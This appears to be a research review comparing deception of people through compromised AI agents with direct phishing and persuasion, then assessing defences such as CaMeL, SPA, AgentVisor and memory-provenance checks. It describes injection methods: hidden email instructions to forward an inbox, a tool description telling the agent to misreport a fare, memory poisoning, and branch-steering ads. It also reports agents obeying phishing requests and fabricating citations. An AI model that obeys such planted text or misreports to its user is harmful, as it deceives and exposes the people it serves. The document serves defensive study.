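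Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. All the personalised emails went to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none. Among people with public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6% in six groups of about 100, or roughly 6% on average. The 10.0% click rate for personalised emails also counts emails that were never delivered, unlike the other rates, and would be 10.4% without them. On a like-for-like basis, personalisation seems to have raised the click rate by a little under 80%.

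The gap between 10% and the 54% reported in 2024 has several likely causes. The university staff had regular training and were warned a week before the emails started. The emails also came from a small model running on the researchers' own hardware, which may be why they did worse than the handwritten ones. AI-written messages have matched human ones in other studies, including *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which covered about 9,000 university staff. A current leading model could probably beat 10%, though reaching 54% among people who aren't expecting the email seems much harder.

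The rate also depends on what counts as success. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an American university sent to its employees between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. In the campaigns that also asked for a password or similar details, 2.99% of recipients handed them over. For an attacker who needs the password, the lower figure is the right value for *d*, and it makes the agent route look about four times better than the click rate does.

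### Persuasion in conversation

A direct attacker can also hold a conversation with the target. In the largest experiments on this, AI systems tried to change people's political opinions by talking to them directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. The most recent version of GPT-4o they tested moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

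Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, so knowing the target seems to matter much less in a political argument than in phishing. In phishing, personal details make the sender look genuine, which isn't necessary when someone has agreed to talk to a chatbot.

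Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured how conversations with AI affected the opinions and actions of 14,779 people. After conversations that averaged seven minutes, participants were more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An attacker may therefore find it easier to get someone to do what they were already inclined to do than to change their mind.

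The petition results probably overstate what a direct attacker could achieve. These participants were paid to talk to the AI, whereas someone who gets a message from a stranger can ignore it. Signing a petition also takes almost no effort.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human ones, but donations didn't differ between the groups. This doesn't contradict the petition results, because an adviser doesn't have to push everyone towards the same choice. It is a reason for caution about studies that measure only trust, since people can rate an adviser highly without acting on the advice.

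### Why these rates can't be compared with HAT-Lab's

In HAT-Lab, people who saw the one-time notice missed the problem in 91.4% of encounters. For several reasons, it would be wrong to compare this with a 10.0% click rate for personalised phishing and conclude that deceiving people through their agents is nine times as effective as deceiving them directly.

HAT-Lab's 91.4% applies only once the agent has been compromised, while a phishing rate counts everyone the attacker emailed, including people who never opened the message. Recipients opened only about 35% of the emails in the campaigns where Hydari and colleagues could track opens. If an attacker compromised the agent in 10% of attempts, the 91.4% would fall to about 9%, slightly below the phishing rate.

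The studies also measure different things. Participants in HAT-Lab counted as deceived if they failed to notice a problem, while targets in a phishing test count as deceived only if they click. Someone who deletes a phishing email because they are busy, without suspecting anything, counts as safe in a phishing test but would count as a victim by HAT-Lab's standard.

Many phishing studies don't measure actions either. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, notes that experiments often record people's judgments instead. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) surveyed people on whether they would click, after telling them what the survey was about. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails. These results help explain why a message might work, but they can't supply a value for *d*.

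### Differences beyond the success rate

An attacker choosing between the routes would consider more than the chance of success.

| | Through the agent | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | The agent has to read, call or remember the attacker's material | The attacker needs an address, and the person has to open the message |
| Cost per target | Mostly the work of designing the attack, with further readers free | A few cents for each personalised email |
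| Knowledge of the target | The attacker has to guess the task but needn't know the person | Personal details make the message more believable |
| Suspicion | Low, because the user asked for the result | Higher, though a well-tailored message reduces it |
| Persistence | As long as the poisoned source or saved note remains | Usually one message, plus whatever belief it leaves |
| Traces | Often nothing in the reply, though the operator may have logs | The person usually still has the message |
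| Repair | One fix by the operator can protect all users | Each person has to learn to spot the trick |

Attackers who deceive people directly can reach them easily and cheaply. Czybik and colleagues found public information for about half of the university's staff, and in a test the university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Generating personalised emails for 4,010 people cost about $120. Heiding and colleagues estimated their cost at about four cents an email, while the same work took 34 minutes per person by hand. Attacking agents can be even cheaper if many of them read the same page, but the attacker may need a lot of effort to find text that works.

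Knowing more about the target doesn't always help the attacker. In the university test, people with the most public information about them clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with more than 12% for people with less. The software tended to turn long profiles into vague emails. The people with the most public information may also have been more careful, as they clicked slightly less on some of the generic emails.

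The difference in suspicion between an agent's answer and a phishing email may be smaller than Li and colleagues assume. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, emails seemed less suspicious when they were better personalised and had a more credible sender. People may be only slightly more suspicious of a convincing email from a supposed colleague than of an agent's answer. Deceiving someone through their agent probably reduces suspicion most when compared with crude mass phishing, which already works badly.

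A clearer advantage of deceiving someone through their agent is that they may see no trace of the attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that whether a successful injection is visible in the agent's final reply depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. An attack designed to make the agent return to the user's task produced the highest rate of unnoticed successes on all four models tested. The study used a language model to judge what was visible and covered only single exchanges, so a user might still discover some of these attacks later.

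A phishing victim can show the email to someone else, and a single report can warn a whole company. But people rarely report these emails. The university employees in Hydari and colleagues' data reported 5.62% of the simulated ones.

### An agent as a filter

Agents can also protect people from direct attacks by reading their email first. In 2024 experiments by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often the model would block legitimate mail.

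If the agent stops a share *s* of phishing emails, the direct route's chance of success falls from *d* to (1 − *s*) × *d*. This makes the agent route look better to an attacker by comparison, but the filtering counts against the broader idea that people who use agents are easier to deceive than people who don't.

Suppose someone without an agent falls for 10% of phishing emails. An agent that stops 97% of phishing emails lowers that to 0.3%. If the attacker also tries to compromise the agent, and this second attack deceives the user 1.8% of the time, the chance that at least one of the two attacks works is about 2%, so the user is much safer with the agent. But if the agent stops only 10% of phishing emails and the attack on it deceives the user 20% of the time, the combined chance is about 27%, and the user would be safer without the agent.

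Recent tests suggest that both kinds of agent exist. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six agents phishing emails from public collections. The agents detected every phishing email and didn't obey any of them, but the collections are mostly old, and the models may have seen some of the emails in training. The researchers then used an automated process to adapt new emails to each agent. These emails used ordinary persuasion, without fake system messages or commands to ignore earlier instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted them fairly well, but the other four agents did far worse.

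Tan and colleagues summarise the results in a susceptibility score:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

D is the share of phishing emails that the agent detected, C is the share whose request it obeyed, and F₁ measures how well it told phishing from legitimate mail. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent obeyed, because an agent that missed every phishing email but obeyed none would still score 0.7. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 with unadapted AI-written emails and 0.95 with adapted ones, a score it could reach only by obeying more than 80% of the requests. In another evaluation of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and obeyed more than 45%. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so nothing was sent.

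When an agent gives away a password by itself, the attacker doesn't need to deceive the user. An agent that screens out attacks poorly can therefore be worse than no agent, and how well it screens them may depend on the operator's settings. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites failure rates of about 9% to 20% for people in controlled phishing tests, and reports that email agents failed more than 97% of the time under the worst instructions tested. Those instructions were optimised to cause failures, and an outside attacker normally can't change them, so the 97% figure is better treated as a warning to operators than as a typical rate.

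Operators can also repair agents faster than anyone can retrain people. For example, correcting how OpenClaw labels group messages would address an attack that worked on every model in LivePI. Training people can backfire. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a simulated phishing email and then seeing a training page made employees up to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time, although better-designed pages largely removed this effect.

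Until the operator makes the repair, though, one flaw in a shared agent exposes all its users at once.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the same falsehood both through a person's agent and directly on the person. HAT-Lab included no direct message, and Salvi and colleagues gave their search group no sales pitch. Sabour and colleagues compared a manipulative assistant with a neutral one, but not with a manipulative stranger.

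The ride-price attack would suit such an experiment well, because the falsehood is one number and the harm is easy to measure. Researchers could give participants a travel budget, let them keep whatever they didn't spend, and randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- An honest agent compares the fares, and nobody tries to mislead the participant.
- An honest agent compares the fares, and QuickRide sends the participant a message saying that MetroHail costs $30.
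- QuickRide's tool description tells the agent to report MetroHail's fare as $30, and the participant gets no message.

The main result would be the share of people who book the more expensive ride. The first group would show how many do so anyway. In the second group, the honest agent would contradict the message, so a fourth group should get the message and book without an agent. Adding this group would help separate the effect of how the deception reaches people, directly or through their agent, from the benefit of having a second source.

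The researchers should count everyone in the third group, including people whose agent ignored the instruction. Otherwise they would measure only *a*, as HAT-Lab did. They should also test several current models, because *c* differs so much between them. They would need about 700 people in each group to distinguish reliably between a 10% and a 15% success rate, which is more than twice the total number of participants in HAT-Lab.

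Participants should also use the agent successfully a few times before the attack, as most real users would have. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 questions with objectively correct answers, and the first four rounds gave them an impression of how helpful their assistant was. Varying the number of honest bookings in the same way would show whether a good record, which a stranger sending a first message doesn't have, makes a later falsehood more effective.

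## Defences for the agent and for the person relying on it

Operators have to protect their users without waiting for that experiment. Most defences either make an agent harder to compromise, which lowers *c*, or help the user reject a false answer, which lowers *a*. Some newer designs instead assume that attackers will sometimes control the model and limit what it can do when that happens.

### Training and filters

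Developers can train a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore any in the material it retrieves. Operators can add a filter, usually a separate model, that blocks outside text that looks like an instruction to the agent. They can also use spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. These measures make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out, because some malicious text will still reach the model and the model may still follow it.

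Filters also handle legitimate instructions poorly, such as a checkout page's request that the shopper log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 open-ended tasks that the agent could complete only by following at least one such helpful instruction. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
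|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT, a plan the agent can revise | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL, a fixed plan | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ProtectAI's filter stopped nearly every attack but also nearly every task. PromptGuard2 did not disrupt ordinary tasks, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. When it detected an attack, it discarded the tool's entire output, including information the agent needed.

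Training gave a better balance between security and usefulness. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, completed 55.0% of the tasks when it wasn't under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time. Attacks on the ordinary Llama model succeeded 11.9% of the time, but it completed only 10.0% of the tasks. A model that can barely use its tools will also fail at many of the attacker's tasks, so the training may have helped more than the small drop in the attack success rate suggests.

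AgentDyn's main comparison used older models because newer ones were probably trained on the well-known attack wording it uses. Developers' own tests have the same problem, and results usually get worse when the attacker can adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks got past spotlighting and eleven other recent defences against injection and related attacks.

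### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach keeps outside text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes Willison's "dual-LLM pattern", in which a privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads outside text directly. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads that text instead.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the workshop dates in the organiser's latest email and send them to a colleague, Ana.

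1. The privileged model sees the request and the available tools. It writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the dates, looks up Ana's address in the user's contacts and sends her the dates.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the email, which contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the dates. Even if it falls for the hidden instruction, it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program contains no forwarding step.
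4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before sending the message, it checks these records against a policy for the mail tool, for example that the recipient's address must come from the user or their contacts.
5. Ana's address meets the policy, so the interpreter sends her the dates.

Step 3 protects the inbox however badly the quarantined model behaves. Step 4 matters when the plan has to use something from the email. If the user had asked the agent to send the dates to whoever the organiser names, an attacker who forged the email could supply their own address without any hidden instruction. The policy would stop that message, but it would also stop the message when the organiser's email was genuine. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool, and *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on those policies being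 correct and complete.

How many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL depends on how predictable the tasks are. Li and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, an older set of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and still completed a large share of the tasks. On their own AgentDyn tasks, it completed none with any of the four models in the main comparison. Only 6 of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas all 60 of AgentDyn's do, so the 0% is a worst case. A company that uses an agent for routine invoices should see a much smaller drop in completed tasks than one that uses it for unpredictable tasks.

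### Successors to CaMeL

SPA (Girrens and Wang, August 2026) also fixes the plan first, and extends the protection to material the agent saves for later. Girrens and Wang tested it on AgentDojo with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano. With a fixed plan alone, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding strict checks on where data could flow stopped those four attacks but reduced completed tasks to 29.0%. About half of all runs ended because the checks rejected the plan, typically because it would have passed data from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool.

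These poor results probably understate the value of the data checks, because most of the test's attacks were attempts to make the agent carry out extra instructions, which a fixed plan already prevents. The data checks are meant for attacks that only change the data, such as putting a false account number on an invoice that the user has asked the agent to pay.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that works by screen and mouse, since it can't know what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Their plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agent kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. Attackers could no longer add steps to the plan, but they could still make the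 agent take the wrong branch. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site.

AgentVisor, by Ying and colleagues, drops the fixed plan to keep the agent flexible. A second model, the visor, audits each tool call the agent proposes. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a brief record of earlier calls, but not the raw outside text. It checks whether the operator allows the tool, whether the call serves the user's request and whether details such as the recipient are correct. If a call fails the audit, the visor returns the reason and the agent can revise the call once.

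Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss in completed tasks of 1.45%. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long. Agents under indirect attack completed 66.7% of their tasks when they could revise a bad call and try again, compared with 13.3% when the visor only blocked it.

AgentVisor reduces task completion far less than CaMeL or SPA does, but its protection is weaker. Its 0.65% is a good measured result, not a guarantee. The visor is itself a language model and can misjudge a call, and the agent's revised call runs without a second audit. The tests also relied on handwritten attacks, including some aimed at the visor, and left out attacks that software optimises against its target.

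*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but learns what is normal from an agent's past runs. For instance, an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it is behaving unusually. The system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let through about 95% of legitimate runs. The method best suits agents that do the same few jobs every day, because a new but legitimate request can look as unusual as an attack.

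### Limits on combined access

To steal private data through an agent, an attacker usually needs the agent to have access to the data, read the attacker's text and be able to send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every injected instruction. Few operators do this, since nearly all the agents in the assessment described earlier had all three abilities.

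A defence can disable one of an agent's tools temporarily, when using it would be risky. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice's agent looks up her account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The agent can also open web pages, so an instruction in the email could make it send the account number to an attacker as part of a web address. To prevent this, a program outside the model withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email, and blocks the request if the model still tries to open the page.

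The agent has to lose access to the sending tool no later than the moment it first reads untrusted text, such as an email. If it reads the email, looks up a secret and only then loses the tool, an injected call can send the secret first. Even if the tool is withdrawn straight after the agent reads the email, an injected call can still send private data the agent already holds from an earlier session.

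Dongol proved that this works, using a precise definition of a leak. Take any two possible values of the user's private data, *s* and *s*′. The agent is secure if

attacker can tell *s* from *s*′ using the real agent ⇒ attacker could also tell them apart using an agent that never obeys outside text

This allows disclosures that the user intended. If Alice's agent sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through an injection has learned only what an ordinary request would have revealed. If the injection also gets the agent to send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no ordinary request would have revealed the code.

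The proof covers any model in which each injection triggers a single call and the secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. It doesn't cover poisoned tools or harmful actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file. The protection also limits what the agent can do, because an agent that has lost its mail tool can't reply to the email it has just read. An agent that refused every call would be perfectly secure by this definition, so an operator has to measure completed tasks separately.

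David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. Even if he is right, the damage could still be limited, because Dongol's proof holds even when the attacker chooses which text the model obeys. An operator can stop an agent from emailing a reset code to a stranger without solving prompt injection. But the limit applies only to what the operator has restricted, and operators tend to loosen restrictions that get in the way of work. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that systems that track data flow often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine those exceptions in particular.

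### Keeping tools as the user approved them

A fixed plan offers less protection against a poisoned tool description, because the planner normally reads the descriptions before writing the plan. Tools therefore need their own safeguards.

When pinning shows that a tool has changed since the user approved it, the app should disable the tool, show the user the old and new text side by side, and ask for approval again. This would catch the instruction QuickRide added a week after approval, but not one that was there from the start.

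For a package that runs on the user's computer, such as postmark-mcp, the app can store a fingerprint of the code as well as the description. If a tool runs on the supplier's servers, the user can't inspect the code, so the supplier can change it without any visible sign.

A supplier can sign a tool with a secret key, which lets the app check that the tool came from whoever holds that key and that nobody has altered it since. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) includes a simple form of signing among its defences. A signature would help a user who knew Postmark's real key to reject an impostor's package. But it proves only where a tool came from, so it wouldn't protect the user from a dishonest supplier who signs a malicious tool.

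Asking users to approve a tool again when its description changes works only if they read what changed. If every minor update triggers a request, users will probably approve them all, as they do with coding agents' commands. Showing only the changed lines would help. Asking again only when a change affects other tools or the user's data would also help, but software would have to recognise such changes reliably.

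Software that scans descriptions for malicious text has not yet solved this problem. A detector in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* caught every attack in two tool-poisoning scenarios, but it also had a very high false-alarm rate when no tool was poisoned.

A more drastic option is to hide the real tool descriptions from the planner. In one version of SPA, a model works out from the user's request alone what kinds of tools the task needs, and the planner writes a plan for these imaginary tools. The system then looks for real tools that match. QuickRide's description would never reach the planner. But about three quarters of the runs failed because the system couldn't match an imaginary tool to a real one, and the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 14.1% even without the strict data checks.

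### Filters and poisoned memory

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, their benchmark for memory poisoning, to test whether four existing defences against prompt injection also keep poisoned content out of an agent's memory.

| Defence | Detected: explicit orders or heavy repetition | Detected: plausible facts, fake records and procedures | False alarms on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
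| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

All four did much worse on plausible text. Adapting three of them to memory attacks improved two, but all three then missed more than half of the plausible cases. A false fact contains no instruction, so this kind of filter has little to detect.

Even PromptArmor's 1.0% false alarm rate could be a nuisance. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents, of which 100 are poisoned. At its overall detection rate of 67.7%, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 15 of every 16 alarms would be false.

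Dash and colleagues propose setting tighter rules about what an agent may save, treating outside material separately, recording where material came from and monitoring saved notes. They didn't test these ideas, but other researchers have tested some.

### Records of where a memory came from

A signature on each memory entry can show who wrote it, but it doesn't protect against an agent summarising a poisoned page and saving the summary, because the agent's signature is genuine. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. If a summary is based on an untrusted web page, the agent can still recall it, but a check outside the model blocks the agent from using it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

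Deciding what counts as influence is difficult. MemLineage scores the influence at each step from 0 to 1 and passes on the untrusted label only if the score is above a threshold. In one of the tests, the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage would label the first four summaries as untrusted but not the fifth. With a lower threshold, it would label more of the later summaries, but presumably also more harmless notes.

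In a simulation of three kinds of memory attack, MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped only one. Another test ran six banking attacks against a set-up that Ouyang and Hou had deliberately made vulnerable. All six succeeded when signatures were the only defence, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The results support the basic idea, but the main simulation did not call a real model, and six attacks are too few to show how the system would cope with a determined attacker.

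SPA follows a stricter rule, under which a summary can never be more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input. It also stores the content of each saved result separately from a short description of it. The planner receives only the descriptions, so it can choose to use last week's invoice without reading its text.

Hiding the content from the planner reduced task completion only slightly. In tasks that ran over several requests, the agent completed 65.9% when the planner saw everything and 62.5% when it saw only descriptions. The strict data checks reduced completion much more, from 62.5% to 35.3%. An operator could therefore adopt separate storage first and apply the strict checks only to payments and other serious actions, although Girrens and Wang didn't test that combination.

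### Confirming and comparing memories

An agent can also ask its user before it saves or acts on something from outside. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a system called PerMIT, in which the user confirms an exact value for use with one tool. If the user approved an address for the mail tool, that approval would not let the payment tool use it.

Requests for confirmation should appear outside the chat. One of the most successful attacks in MPBench planted an instruction that took effect after a routine reply from the user, so an ordinary "yes" in conversation is a poor safeguard. A separate confirmation box helps only if the user can tell whether the value being confirmed is right, which is easy for their own preferences but hard for a supplier's bank details.

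Consistency checks don't need the user's involvement. A-MemGuard (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves several related memories, works out what each would lead the agent to do, and flags any that disagrees with the rest. For example, if four memories about urgent payment requests would lead the agent to check with the finance department and a fifth would lead it to pay immediately, A-MemGuard would flag the fifth. It stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson and consults it before later actions.

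Wei and colleagues report that the method reduced attack success by more than 95%. They report a smaller reduction, of more than 60%, for attacks that planted false records indirectly, through the agent's normal use.

In an independent test, *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from A-MemGuard, which it adapted to its own benchmark and ran with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The average attack success rate fell only from 58.8% to 50.6%, and the agent gave a wrong answer in 2.4% of cases where its memory was clean. Nearly all the benefit came against one type of attack, which changes the order in which the agent learns from its experiences. The success rate of that attack fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. When the researchers wrote poisoned content straight into memory, the rate stayed at 31.7%.

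The two results don't necessarily conflict. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is genuine, so that a false note can be rejected when it disagrees with the majority. Several of Pan and colleagues' attacks don't leave a reliable majority. In one, every memory is true, but the attacker influences which ones the agent keeps. An agent that remembers only the occasions when skipping a check did no harm will have consistent memories and draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) likewise found that A-MemGuard worked against small numbers of forged entries but failed once the forgeries became the consensus.

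A-MemGuard therefore works best when an agent has a large memory with many notes on the same subject. It can do little to protect a new agent or a fact that appears in only one note, such as a supplier's account number.

Operators also need to repair the damage from an attack, including anything the agent has since based on a false note. The survey describes a memory system, Zep Agent Skills, that tracks which past tasks support each saved procedure. If someone deletes the record of one of those tasks, the system withdraws the procedure until someone repairs it.

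### False statements that need no forbidden action

Designs such as CaMeL and AgentVisor control what an agent does, but an agent can mislead its user without doing anything forbidden. The table shows how these designs apply to attacks like those described earlier.

| What the attacker wants | Does it need an action the user didn't ask for? | Would a check on actions stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
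| Redirect a payment the user requested | No, only a false account number | Only if it checks where the number came from |
| Save a false preference | Yes, a write to memory | Only if it covers memory |
| Leave an urgent email out of a summary | No | No |
| Report MetroHail's $20 fare as $30 | No | No |

In the CaMeL example, an email forged to look like the organiser's could give the wrong workshop dates. The program would run as planned and send them to Ana. If the user had asked only for a summary, the quarantined model could write a false one, and the interpreter would display it without detecting a problem.

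In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues, including CaMeL co-creators Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, acknowledge that the two-model design fixes which actions run and in what order, but doesn't prevent malicious content from shaping what the quarantined model returns. Policies on where data may go can stop some of the resulting harm, but they can do little when the result is just text for the user to read.

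Sequeira and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only the agent's text, such as those that produce a wrong email summary or put a phishing link in a reply. These attacks involve no tool call that their system could intercept. AgentVisor's 0.65% likewise includes only harmful tasks that the agent carried out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), which presents a later defence called COBRA, leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form content. An agent could therefore have an attack success rate of zero in all these tests and still give its user false summaries.

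Isolation can still reduce the problem. If the plan has the quarantined model summarise each email separately, an instruction in a marketing email can distort the summary of that email but can't remove the summary of the email about the deadline. Isolation would also help against the ride-price attack if the model comparing the fares never receives QuickRide's description. It wouldn't help when the false statement comes from the agent's only source. It would also make some summaries worse, because summarising well often requires reading several messages together.

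### Showing the user where an answer came from

When the agent's defences let a false statement through, the user is the last person who can catch it. An app could make this easier by showing the source beside each claim. In the ride-price attack, a user who saw "MetroHail's tool: $20" next to the agent's figure of $30 would only have to compare two numbers.

These source labels need to come from software outside the model, because a compromised agent can make up a citation as easily as it can make up a fare. One of the agents in HAT-Lab did make up its citations. Systems like CaMeL and SPA already record where each value came from to check the agent's actions, so they could show the same records to the user. This seems the most promising way to use those records against deception, but the published evaluations measure only attacks and completed tasks, not whether people notice the deception.

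A label can also be accurate but unhelpful. If someone breaks into the organiser's account and sends the wrong dates, the label will correctly name the organiser's email. People may not act even on informative labels, since "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what shoppers chose. But those labels only disclosed a seller's interest. Showing the original fare would give people the correct answer, which should be harder to ignore.

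### Approval screens outside the model

An approval screen should show exactly what will happen, because general permission to use a tool is easy to abuse. In Dongol's example, an agent needs Alice's approval before it sends anything. She approves a reply, but an injected instruction makes the agent try to send her private data first. If she approved only the use of the mail tool, the agent sends the private data and uses up her approval, so her reply is never sent. If she approved the exact text, the system refuses the injected message.

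*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) puts the approval step in a separate channel that the model can't alter, so the model can't misdescribe what the user is agreeing to. Its threat model includes a fully compromised model that floods the user with approval requests. The design assumes that the channel is secure, but it leaves open how carefully the user reads each request.

Researchers have tested approvals and warnings on people more than they have tested source labels. People missed most of the dangerous commands in the test of coding approvals, and they missed most of HAT-Lab's attacks even when an alert interrupted them. Neither test used a screen that showed an action's exact details alongside the source of each detail, so such a screen might work better. It would still need to appear rarely, to avoid approval fatigue.

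### Confirmation through a second channel

Some details can't be verified from inside the system. *PlanGuard* (2026), another defence that plans in isolation, acknowledges this limit with the example request "Pay the bill in the email". Its planner can confirm that the user wants to pay something, but it can't independently determine the right account number. Girrens and Wang describe a delayed version, in which an agent saves the details of a poisoned invoice on Monday and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice.

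The user can settle the matter by phoning the supplier on a number they already have, just as the recruiter could consult the licensing body's register. This works even when the agent's answer looks normal, because the user doesn't have to notice anything odd. The check has to be independent, so a phone number from the same invoice is worthless, as is a second answer from the same agent if it draws on the same poisoned note.

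The argument for this kind of check rests on reasoning rather than on trials with users of compromised agents. The check's obvious weakness is the effort it takes, since someone who has to phone a supplier about every bill gains little from having an agent pay the bills. Operators could require the call only when an account number is new or has changed, which is when a false number would do the most harm.
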